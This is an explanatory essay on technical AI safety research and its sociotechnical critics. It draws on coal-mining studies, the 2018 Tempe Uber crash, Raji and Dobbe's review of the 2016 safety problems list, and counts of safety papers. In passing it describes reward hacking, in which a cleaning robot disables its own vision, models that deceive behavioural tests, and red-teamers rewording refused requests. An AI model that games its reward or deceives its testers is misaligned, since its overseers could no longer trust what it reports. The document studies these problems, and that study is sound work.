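# Technical AI safety research and the concerns of affected communities

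## What technical AI safety studies and what its critics ask for

Technical AI safety research tries to prevent harm by changing, testing or monitoring AI models and their training. Large AI companies employ people to do it, and governments have begun to fund it. Its critics, many of whom study the social effects of AI, think that its researchers focus too narrowly on the models when looking for sources of harm. They say that much of the harm comes from the employers, agencies and companies that use the models, and that it falls on people whom nobody consulted.

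### The research agenda

Researchers in the field have long worried about training systems on the wrong objective. Developers cannot write down everything that people care about, so they train a system on something measurable, called a proxy objective. For example, a customer-service program that is rewarded for each complaint it marks as closed may learn to close complaints without resolving them. Alignment is the broader task of making a system's behaviour match intended goals or values. Part of the dispute is over whose goals and values those should be.

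For chatbots, the usual method is preference training. Developers collect judgements from people or another AI model about which of several answers is better, and adjust the chatbot accordingly. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first use these judgements to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then use its score, which is also a proxy objective, to guide the chatbot's training. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain that the method is appealing because, on complex language tasks, people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

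That advantage shrinks as models come to know more than the people who supervise them, and research on oversight tries to compensate. In one proposal, called debate, the model defends its answer against an opponent, usually a copy of itself, and a supervisor who cannot tell whether the answer is right decides who won. To test such a method, researchers can choose tasks that the model does better than the supervisor but worse than an expert. The expert then checks how far the supervisor got the model to behave as desired. Researchers hope that a method that passes this test will still work where no expert exists.

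Robustness researchers study whether a model keeps behaving well when its inputs change, especially when someone changes them on purpose. In red-teaming, testers act as malicious users, for instance by rewording a refused request until the chatbot complies. Interpretability researchers study the computations between input and output. An early, simple result was a picture showing which parts of an input most affected the output. Researchers now aim for a causal account of what the model does internally, partly because a deceptive model might pass every test of its outward behaviour. Tests for dangerous capabilities check, for example, whether a language model can give instructions for making a dangerous chemical.

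*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) traces the field to concern that AI systems could endanger humanity, including the older idea of a "technological singularity", and names the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among its prominent supporters. In 2021 the field had workshops at the large machine-learning conferences but no conference of its own. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already given it a technical programme. That paper, as quoted by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, was concerned with "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design.

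The fear of disaster persisted and has since entered law and company policy as "catastrophic risk". In those documents, the term means harm above a high threshold of deaths or damage, or harm from a short list of causes.

### Coal mines and the word "sociotechnical"

Critics of this agenda often ask for a sociotechnical approach, which treats a technology and the people, organisations, incentives and rules around it as a single system. The word comes from studies of British coal mining, as Trist (1981), who helped to coin it, recounts in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*.

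In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London research body, was looking at ways to raise industrial output. In the newly nationalised coal mines, productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation. Men were leaving for the factories, those who stayed were absent about a fifth of the time, and disputes were frequent even though conditions of employment had improved. Before mechanisation, small groups of miners had taken responsibility for the whole cycle of getting coal. The machines brought "longwall" working, on a much larger scale. Managers broke the job into single tasks, gave each man one, and left the coordination to supervisors, whose control Trist describes as coercive.

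Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found groups of miners in a new seam, the Haighmoor, exchanging roles and shifts among themselves with very little supervision. Better roof control had made short faces workable there. The area general manager had devised the technical scheme, and the men, with union support, had proposed how to staff it. Trist visited the seam and reports low absence, few accidents and high output, while the conventional parts of the same pit had all the industry's usual troubles. The miners told him that they had adapted their arrangements from practices that predated machines.

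Trist and Bamforth concluded that engineers had been designing whatever organisation the machinery seemed to require, and that nobody had taken account of how this harmed the people in it. The Haighmoor men had shown that a mine could mechanise further and organise its work differently. Output and job satisfaction both depended on how well the equipment and the social arrangements fitted each other, so improving either one separately was not enough.

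One seam is weak evidence for that, but Trist, Higgin and colleagues later compared two matched longwall faces at neighbouring pits in the Durham coalfield and published the results in *Alternative Work Organizations*. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own pay arrangement. On the other, 41 men worked as one team, rotated through the tasks and shared their pay equally. Absence was 20.0 per cent of possible shifts on the conventional face and 8.2 per cent on the team's. The shift that cleared the coal ended with work behind schedule in 69 per cent of cycles on the conventional face and 5 per cent on the team's. Output was 67 per cent of the estimated potential on the conventional face and 95 per cent on the team's.

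Pay explains much of this. Management paid the cuttermen on the conventional face by the yard, a measure AI researchers would call a proxy objective. The cuttermen therefore did not much mind leaving coal behind for the next group to dig out. A quarter of all time on that face went on extra work that one group had made for another, and nobody had a reason to stop it because that work was paid too.

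The figures need some caution because the researchers chose the two most extreme forms of organisation they had met. The coal seams also differed somewhat, and the 67 per cent figure is not adjusted for poorer haulage on the conventional face. The team's members had formed it themselves, so their willingness may explain part of its success. Machinery did not end group working everywhere. Allsop and Wray's *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* finds that British miners' groups kept much of their autonomy through new technologies and payment systems, and lost it only when management imposed full automation with surveillance. This broadly fits the Tavistock conclusion, since it suggests that managers had choices about how machines would change the work.

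System safety engineers also treat safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators and managers. They look for hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss such as death, injury or exclusion. Badly set roof supports on a coal face are one example. On the conventional face, the men who set the supports were paid by the ton of coal they shovelled, and they took less care over the supports than the next shift would have wanted. An inspection of the timber alone would not have revealed the pay arrangement.

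People in AI policy now use "sociotechnical" so loosely that it can mean very little. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf, of the research institute Data & Society, complain that some documents leave the term undefined and that some technologists use it to dismiss difficulties they don't want to take responsibility for. They want to reserve it for an empirical method that explains a technology's results by how design, labour, bureaucracy and power interact. They consider correcting training data and finding vulnerabilities necessary, but object that a policy made only of such measures implies that responsibility extends no further than the technical system.

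### Affected communities, and who speaks for them

Many of the critics work in AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability, transparency and social harm in AI. Researchers in the field publish chiefly at two conferences, FAccT and AIES. A typical study might test whether a program that screens job applications rejects women more often than equally qualified men. Other studies cover privacy, misinformation, the use of artists' work without consent, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Some researchers call the field FATE for short, as Stanford HAI did in its 2024 report, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*.

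The rejected applicants in that example are an affected community, meaning a group of people who bear the effects of an AI system, whether or not they use it or had any say in it. The employer is the customer, and the applicants may never learn that the program exists.

It is hard to say who speaks for such a group, even when its members have a union. In the coal studies, several union bodies could each claim to represent miners. The miners and the local union at the Haighmoor colliery welcomed the researchers, but the coal board's divisional management then stopped the work because it feared the shift of power that self-governing groups would bring. In the East Midlands, the regional union negotiated special pay for the men who operated new equipment, which divided the face groups. The Durham union sent the research report to its national executive, but the Tavistock Institute never received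 an answer. When Trist and others tried self-governing sections again in an American mine in the 1970s, miners left out of the experiment resented the privileges of those in it, and the issue split the union.

People affected by an AI system often do not belong to an organization that could elect someone to represent them. Researchers and campaigners may speak for them, and may do it well, but nobody elected them to do so. A company that consults "the community" can also choose whom to invite. A demand that affected people be heard therefore also needs a way to tell whether the right people have been heard.

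### Lazar and Nelson's argument

"AI safety on whose terms?", published in *Science* in July 2023, is the best-known short statement of the criticism. It was written by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They observed that large language models had spread quickly and that people alarmed by them were turning to the field of AI safety for answers. AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in the field while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Governments were following. Britain was planning a summit and had put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute, one of several government institutes that test advanced AI models. Research priorities were therefore being settled, and Lazar and Nelson judged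 the prevailing technical agenda inadequate to the critical questions. They concluded that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

The last step is the boldest, because it holds that only a sociotechnical approach will limit even the dangers that technical researchers have chosen to work on. That goes further than saying technical work leaves important questions open. Lazar still wants the technical work, and at a Stanford workshop later that year he called for combining it with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society.

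His criticism, and that of others like him, comes down to three claims:

1. Safety researchers frame failure as a departure from the developer's intent.
2. Their research leaves out certain harms and certain people.
3. Their technical remedies fail unless institutions change as well.

The claim about intent has some support in the field's own definitions. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) refers to "unintended" behaviour, as does a definition from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. By that standard, a system that injures someone while doing exactly what its maker wanted has not failed. The longwall machinery, for example, cut coal as its designers intended. Tests for dangerous capabilities complicate the charge because they address the risk of a user's bad purpose, and a perfectly obedient model can still fail them. Even so,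 whoever designs the test decides which requests count as dangerous.

Evidence for the claim about omission has to come from what researchers publish and whom they study. Definitions give a first hint. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2021 definition by researchers at UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI that emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks". They also observe that people in the field often treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to safety or outside it.

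Some of the strongest support for the claim about institutions comes from safety researchers themselves. In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger describes a "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it is useless. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before anyone has grounds to trust it, and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge. Krueger imagines a developer who stands to make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, but the developer would bear almost none of that loss. On this argument, partial technical progress could temporarily increase the danger unless the incentives change. Critch (2024), an AI researcher, makes a related point in *Safety isn't safety without a social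 model*, which argues that no field of technical work, including alignment, is sure to help regardless of how others apply it, although people want such a field.

Neither argument shows that technical remedies always fail. A fix that kept working in an unreformed company would disprove that claim, but the weaker claim that technical remedies are often insufficient could still be true.

### Two answers about scope

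A safety researcher can reply that every field limits its scope. An engineer who studies metal fatigue in bridges does not deny that people drown in floods. Similarly, someone may spend a career on interpretability while believing that biased hiring software does great harm and that others are better placed to stop it. This reply answers the charge of indifference well and considerably weakens the claim about omission. It is less effective against the claim about institutions, which is that the field may fail at its own chosen task.

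It also assumes that the boundary has no effect on what lies outside it. The label "safety" has greater consequences than "metal fatigue". Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a discipline influence who collaborates with whom, what gets funded, and which experts politicians listen to. If a government wants to make AI safe and invites only people who call themselves safety researchers, a division of labour among academics determines whose injuries the state will address.

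For that reason the two philosophers reject the narrow boundary. Under their Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, so work on discrimination counts on the same terms as work on bioterrorism. They contrast this with a Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field to work on large-scale harm from future systems, and an Engineering Conception, which limits it to work using the methods of safety engineering. They ask which concept would be best to have, judged by how well it explains what holds the field together and how much it helps to reduce harm. They don't claim to describe how people in the field use the term, since many use it differently.

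Their case for continuity is more persuasive. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training text. Most technical safety research uses present-day models, and its methods apply whatever the size of the harm. If two teams ran similar experiments and only one added a paragraph about future systems, only that team would be doing safety research under the Catastrophic Conception. They also fear that a narrow definition would let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

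The argument about reducing harm is weaker. It compares a research community that chooses projects purely by how much harm they will prevent with communities that first rule some projects out, so the unrestricted community is almost guaranteed to do better. It is unclear whether real funders and conference committees would choose so well under a broader label, and specialists may gain something from working among people who share their problems. One objection to the argument is that catastrophes deserve priority because so much is at stake. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still get priority wherever it merited it, just not automatically. They suspect it would not prove more valuable than other work, but they offer no estimate.

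Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, supported the broad definition of AI safety in November 2023, when she asked policymakers to address threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as threats to humanity as a whole. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, noted that many applauded her mention of current harms, but that the speech still tied policy firmly to "safe AI".

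Even the Safety Conception leaves out some of what the critics want. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, and they see accountability mainly as a matter of justice for people whom AI systems have already harmed. A warehouse worker who wants a vote on the software that sets her shifts may have a good complaint even if she cannot point to any injury from it, but their definition would place that complaint outside AI safety.

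## Three accidents set against a 2016 list of safety problems

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested the 2016 paper that gave technical AI safety its programme against actual failures. They wrote the first version for a workshop in 2020, when both were at the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University. They took three of the five problems in the 2016 paper and looked for real cases of each, including two fatal car crashes and a failed hospital project. They concluded that the list was useful but too narrow to explain the cases. Their evidence supports part of that conclusion, though they get some important facts wrong.

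### The 2016 list

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues wanted to shift discussion of AI accidents from superintelligent machines to problems researchers could study through experiments. They defined an accident as a situation in which a designer "had in mind" some objective or task, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The definition does not mention what anyone else near the machine wanted or expected.

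They illustrated five kinds of problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean, and its objective mentions only cleaning.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object.
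- Safe exploration: while trying out ways of mopping, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: the robot has learned to clean factory floors and uses the same harsh materials in an office.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a badly specified objective. In the scalable oversight problem, the designer knows the right objective, but it is impractical to check often whether the system is meeting it. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can occur even when the objective is correct, the first because the system is still learning and the second because it has learned from unsuitable examples.

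"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes technical remedies, most of which have complications. To discourage side effects, a designer might penalise the robot according to the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the present state of the room, s_i, and its initial state, s_0. But the robot would then try to stop people from moving things. A better baseline is the state the room would have reached if the robot had done nothing, although "nothing" is hard to define for a robot already carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues also recognised that a broken vase matters because somebody minds. They treated side effects as a stand-in for negative externalities, costs that fall on others. Other people therefore appear in the paper as parties whose interests the designer should get the machine to respect.

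### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49 (KPBS, 2019), who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator, an Uber employee, sat at the wheel to take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents to find causes and recommend changes, and does not assign fault or legal liability. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. At each change it discarded the record of where she had been,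 so it could not detect that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, known as action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to take control during that second, but the car gave her no alert during it. When the delay ended, preventing the collision would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use, and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The software sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

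The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the drive. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the driving system. The contributing factors included three failings at Uber's self-driving unit, which the board attributed to an inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people supervising a machine to stop paying attention. The other factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transportation department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

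Raji and Dobbe write that the board declared the company's "inadequate safety culture" to be the official cause. The board did use that phrase, but in its list of contributing factors. This is a serious mistake because their argument relies on what official investigators concluded.

Their emphasis is easier to defend, because the investigation focused on Uber's safety culture and on the lack of requirements for testing on public roads. The board made two recommendations to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. It also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber could have planned for the operator's lapse.

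Raji and Dobbe underrate the engineering, however. They say the primary causes lay in how people engaged with the safety features rather than in how the features functioned. But Uber had arranged for the Volvo's factory collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with those systems on, varying Herzberg's speed and angle in 20 ways. The car missed her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber ran its own simulation with its September 2018 software, which recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

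Both companies had an interest in the results, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But the simulations suggest that a technical fix would probably have saved her life, even with the same inattentive operator, the same managers and the same state rules. This is evidence against the claim that technical remedies fail unless institutions also change, though it doesn't explain why a company had switched off a working remedy that was already in the car.

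The crash is a doubtful example of unsafe exploration. In the 2016 paper, a machine explores when it takes an action that looks less than ideal in order to learn from it. Uber's car was following its plan when it hit Herzberg, while the company was experimenting by collecting data on public roads. Raji and Dobbe in effect apply the word to the firm instead of the machine. This is useful because it raises the question of who agreed to take part in the experiment, since nobody asks pedestrians to consent to a road test.

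Other passages in the 2016 paper fit the crash closely. On distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues want a system to recognise when it is performing badly, and then to act cautiously or ask for help. Uber's software kept relabelling the object ahead, which was a sign of bad performance, but it treated each new label as a fresh start. On human oversight, they warn that a machine may act too fast for people to judge its actions, and that it needs something safe to do while it waits for them. Uber's car waited a full second for its operator while travelling at about 43 mph. They also mention a robot helicopter with a fixed routine that overrides its learned behaviour near the ground. Volvo's emergency braking could have played roughly the same role in Uber's car.

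The 2016 paper's definition of an accident fits less well. Uber's designers meant the car to hold off braking, and it did. They also expected a system under development to fail sometimes, which is why they put an operator in the car. Nobody wanted the death, but the designers intended much of the behaviour that led to it.

### Autopilot in Florida and Watson in Houston

Raji and Dobbe pair the Tempe accident with a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, in which a Tesla Model S using Autopilot ran into a truck. In the findings they quote, the NTSB wrote that the car did not recognise the impending crash, and so neither slowed down nor warned the driver. The board also found that the driver had relied too much on the automation, and that monitoring the driver's interaction with the steering wheel was an ineffective way for Autopilot to check engagement. Raji and Dobbe add that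 the driver was "bewildered and terrified". The findings they quote don't mention fear, and overreliance suggests that the driver was not watching.

Their argument is stronger for safe interruptibility, which means that a person can override a machine. The Tesla had this property, since the driver could have braked at any time. Testing for it would show whether the driver can override the car, but not whether the driver is still paying attention after an hour on a straight road.

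For scalable oversight they chose the Oncology Expert Advisor, a version of IBM's Watson software meant to recommend treatments at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The centre invested $62 million in it over five years. By their account, privacy law kept Watson from using patient records, so its advice came from official guidelines and journal articles and was often too general to help. Watson also adapted poorly. In 2018 a new drug for tumours with a particular genetic mutation won approval on results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Experts revised the lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions.

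A drug from 2018 cannot have contributed to the end of the project, because the article that Raji and Dobbe cite for that ending appeared in 2017. They also say that an internal investigation found that the tool fell short of the "gold standard" of medicine, but the document they cite is, according to its title, a special review of procurement procedures. A review of how a hospital bought its software is a weak source for judging how well the software chose cancer treatments.

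Watson is not a good example of scalable oversight either. In the 2016 list, that problem arises when somebody can judge a system's work but it is impractical to do so every time. One of the experiments that Amodei and colleagues propose gives a learning agent its reward in only 10 per cent of episodes, to see whether it can still learn nearly as fast. The evaluator's attention is scarce in that experiment, whereas Watson lacked patient records for legal reasons, and a more efficient way for oncologists to mark its answers would not have supplied them.

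The case loosely resembles this problem, because the guidelines served as a proxy for what helps a patient, and the 2016 paper discusses proxies that are easy to evaluate under this heading. Distributional shift better describes the trouble with the new drug, since medical practice had moved away from the material Watson relied on.

It is also hard to call the project an accident, because it ended before any physician trusted the tool enough to use it on patients. MD Anderson lost a great deal of money, but this account includes no injuries to patients. The doctors' reluctance seems to have worked as a safeguard, and a researcher who examined only the model would not have found it.

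### Harm that the machine does not do

Raji and Dobbe make a stronger case about side effects. In the 2016 paper, a side effect is typically something the designer overlooked. Raji and Dobbe point out that a company may know about a harm and accept it because it falls on people with less power. One of their examples is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations, which exposed customers' private records. Customers sued, and Netflix cancelled a recommendation contest. American law protects video records unusually well, and they doubt that Netflix would have cancelled the contest without the legal threat.

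They also include what they call harms of production, such as badly paid data labelling and pollution from large-scale computing. A better penalty for side effects might teach a robot to avoid every vase in the building, but it would not reduce these harms, because they do not result from anything the robot does. This is good evidence for the charge that the technical agenda leaves out certain harms, and it does not depend on a disputed reading of an accident report.

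### Tempe as a hazard analysis

An engineer who wanted to prevent another crash like the one in Tempe would need a method that covered both the braking software and the managers. System safety engineers have developed such methods. As Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, explain, these engineers hold that an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the danger may come from how the components interact. (AUC is a common score for the performance of a model.)

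Nancy Leveson, an engineer, built this idea into a model called STAMP, which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller may be a person, a machine or an organisation. It takes control actions, such as braking a car or granting a permit, and receives feedback about the results. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is the hazard analysis based on this model. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, including managers and regulators. For each control action, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, take it at all, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might do any of these things.

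In the Tempe accident, the loss is the death of a road user. The hazard is a car heading toward a person while neither the software nor the operator is acting to avoid a collision.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Held off braking for one second, then planned only a gradual slowdown | Detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but lost her track at each new label |
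| Operator | Began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact | Had a clear view of the road but was looking down; the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Uber's managers | Removed the second operator and kept Volvo's emergency braking off | Had video of the operators and rarely reviewed it |
| State of Arizona | Allowed testing without first reviewing its safety | Did not require companies to submit a plan for managing the risks |

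Uber's managers had the most ways to prevent the crash. The company had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations was supposed to do the safety manager's job. In autumn 2017, managers cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had simplified the second person's task of logging events, and that the smaller crews allowed it to use more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

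A camera in each car recorded the operator. Managers seldom checked the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible infraction. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Nine received more training and nine lost their jobs. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone.

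The 18 cases were evidence that the main safeguard was unreliable, but managers treated them as individual misconduct. If they had also asked whether one person can keep watching a machine that seldom needs help, the same cases would have given them a reason to keep the second operator.

Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving applications to test, and still had none when the NTSB finished its work 20 months after the crash. The federal road safety agency accepted safety self-assessments from companies but did not require them. Eight days after the crash, the governor had Uber's testing privileges suspended. The state could therefore stop the tests, but it had no procedure that might have led it to do so before the fatal crash.

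The decision about Volvo's emergency braking was less careless than it looks in the table. Volvo and Uber both considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Some accident theorists think that adding a control can create new dangers by making the system more complex. Leveson replies, and Kroll and colleagues agree, that a control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and check it against that model. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo to decide which system should have priority, so that both could run at once.

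### Older disasters

Prosecutors charged the Tempe operator with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues call her a "moral crumple zone", a term the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined for someone who takes the blame when a larger system fails. The term is only partly fair, because she had real control and did not use it. In a police test at the site, an officer driving the same car could see a person at the edge of the road from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But people who supervise automation predictably lose attention, and Uber had left her as the only safeguard.

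Kroll and colleagues compare the AI industry with the organisations behind several older disasters. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in temperatures below those for which the rockets were designed, because rubber seals could fail in the cold. The launch went ahead anyway because of pressure at NASA and its contractor. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the underlying process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a degraded condition because nothing visibly bad has happened yet.

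In the 1980s the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, killed and injured several patients. People discounted the incidents because they were confident in the machine's design. Boeing later added a subsystem to its 737 MAX airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough to show it was safe. The airliner's version differed in ways Boeing had not explained to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

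These cases suggest different remedies. Better tests of the seals would have done little to prevent the Challenger accident, because the engineers already knew about the danger but lacked the authority to stop the launch. The 737 MAX case resembles distributional shift as described in the 2016 list, because Boeing moved a tested part into a new setting. A technical researcher might well have caught the problem, but Kroll and colleagues say that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many of the relevant safety activities.

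Kroll and colleagues draw these lessons from organisations that failed, which weakens the comparison. Many rushed companies with ambitious growth targets have never had a catastrophe, so we cannot tell from these cases how often such conditions lead to one. They also warn that a company cannot install a safety culture like an operating system, which would apply equally to an AI laboratory. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish putting in place a safety management system. On Kroll and colleagues' view, that would help only if managers were prepared to lose time and money when somebody raised a concern.

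### Scope, and the list of losses

The defense that every field limits its scope applies well to the 2016 paper. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but would discuss another class of problem. Near the end, they listed questions from several of those fields and called research on them urgent. They also said that good methods for limiting side effects would not replace extensive testing or designers' careful thought about each system.

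Raji and Dobbe partly allow for this, since they grant that the existing vocabulary captures a range of real problems. In their conclusion, they go further and say that the reported causes of many such cases are hardly ever technological malfunctions. A handful of selected cases cannot establish that, and Tempe is a poor example of it because the software tracked a pedestrian for more than five seconds without once classifying her correctly.

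Hazard analysis also has a scope problem, because somebody has to choose which losses to list. Kroll and colleagues adapted their title from Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. At that time, car makers presented safety as a matter of roads, driver education and law enforcement. Nader wanted them to count harm to pedestrians, as well as the "second collision", in which the occupants hit the inside of the car. A manufacturer with the older view could have done a thorough hazard analysis that omitted both.

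Analysts may also fail to foresee a loss they have listed. Kroll and colleagues describe a program for allocating health care that used patients' past costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Because of structural inequalities, less money is spent on caring for Black patients in the United States than for other patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers missed this bias even though they had been explicitly concerned about bias.

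Analysts also have to decide where the system ends. The Tempe table covers levels from the software up to the state but omits the city. The city had laid decorative brick on the median at the crash site in a pattern that looked like a footpath, and had put up signs forbidding people to cross there. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. The NTSB did not name the bricks as a cause, but the city replaced them with rocks after the crash.

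Kroll and colleagues accept that an analysis is valid only within the scope its authors choose, and they want the definition of losses opened to democratic discussion. They also cite research showing that AI companies usually consult outsiders late and rarely include people who are affected by a product but do not use it. Herzberg was one of those people. The Tempe fire department told investigators that she had no home address, so even a letter about the tests to every household in the city would probably not have reached her.

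## What safety papers count as harm and who writes them

Researchers have sorted thousands of papers by subject or author and counted them. These counts are better evidence for the charge that safety researchers overlook certain harms and people than three accidents, which are too few to show what a whole field leaves out. Each count needs a rule for deciding which papers are about safety, and the rules differ so much that the counts partly cover different sets of papers.

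### Harm in the abstracts

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a preprint from November 2026, provides the count that bears most directly on affected communities. Silva collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and the others are FAccT, AIES and a smaller ethics meeting called EAAMO. A language model sorted the papers into AI safety, AI ethics, the reliability of ordinary models, and everything else. Silva instructed it to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, because a second pass could remove wrongly included papers but not recover wrongly excluded ones.

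In the second pass, a related model with longer instructions removed papers that mentioned safety or ethics only in passing, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The model recorded whether each abstract mentioned any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, even in one sentence. It also coded how each abstract treated race, after first copying out the relevant phrase.

None of the 2,182 safety abstracts names Black or African-diaspora communities. Eight mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset. Harm to people appears in 11.3 per cent of safety abstracts and 77.8 per cent of ethics abstracts, while 37 per cent of safety abstracts describe no harm of any kind. Nearly all the safety papers use automated metrics. About 1 per cent study people, compared with roughly 10 per cent of ethics papers, and 0.4 per cent audit a system, compared with roughly 5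 per cent of ethics papers.

Ethics researchers seldom mention Black communities either, doing so in only 77 abstracts (1.8 per cent). At that rate, about 40 of the safety abstracts would have mentioned them, so chance is a poor explanation for none of them doing so.

Silva's count covers only abstracts, so it would miss a team that tested a chatbot on several dialects but reported the results halfway through the paper. Researchers may also be working on something that would protect people they never mention. More than a third of the safety papers are about interpretability, and only 2 per cent of those mention harm to people, compared with 22 per cent of papers on red-teaming and 46 per cent of those on auditing and third-party evaluation. The overall figure is therefore low partly because so many safety researchers study mechanisms.

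The coding rules lower the figure further. Silva told the model not to count catastrophic risk on its own, or generic "harmful content", as harm to people. Oddly, an abstract that warned only of human extinction would count as mentioning no harm to people.

Silva also reports that catastrophic risks are almost absent from the safety papers. Only 28 of them, or 1.3 per cent, are mainly about biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, deceptive models, or ways to contain a model that may be working against its developers. But the tally gives each paper only one main topic, so work on training or oversight is counted under those topics even when fear of a catastrophe motivates it. The corpus also leaves out preprints and company reports, where a good deal of safety research first appears.

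To check the coding, Silva ran a second language model, from a different developer, on samples of the papers. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, corrects for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.91 for whether an abstract names Black communities and 0.70 for whether it mentions harm to people. It was only 0.46 for whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to stay in the study, although a statistic less sensitive to uneven category sizes gives 0.79.

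One of the preprint's authors then judged 131 disagreements and sided with the original model in 73 per cent. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any shared mistakes remain. The original model had also missed some abstracts that imply a community without naming it, for example by referring to "dark-skinned patients".

### How much depends on the definition

Silva's rules classify research on social bias in language models as ethics unless its authors treat the bias mainly as a safety problem. A paper about how a chatbot treats Black users therefore probably won't be counted as a safety paper. Silva acknowledges this and offers three checks that are supposed to be independent of the classes. But the rate at which safety papers mention race does depend on the classes, because they determine which papers count as safety papers.

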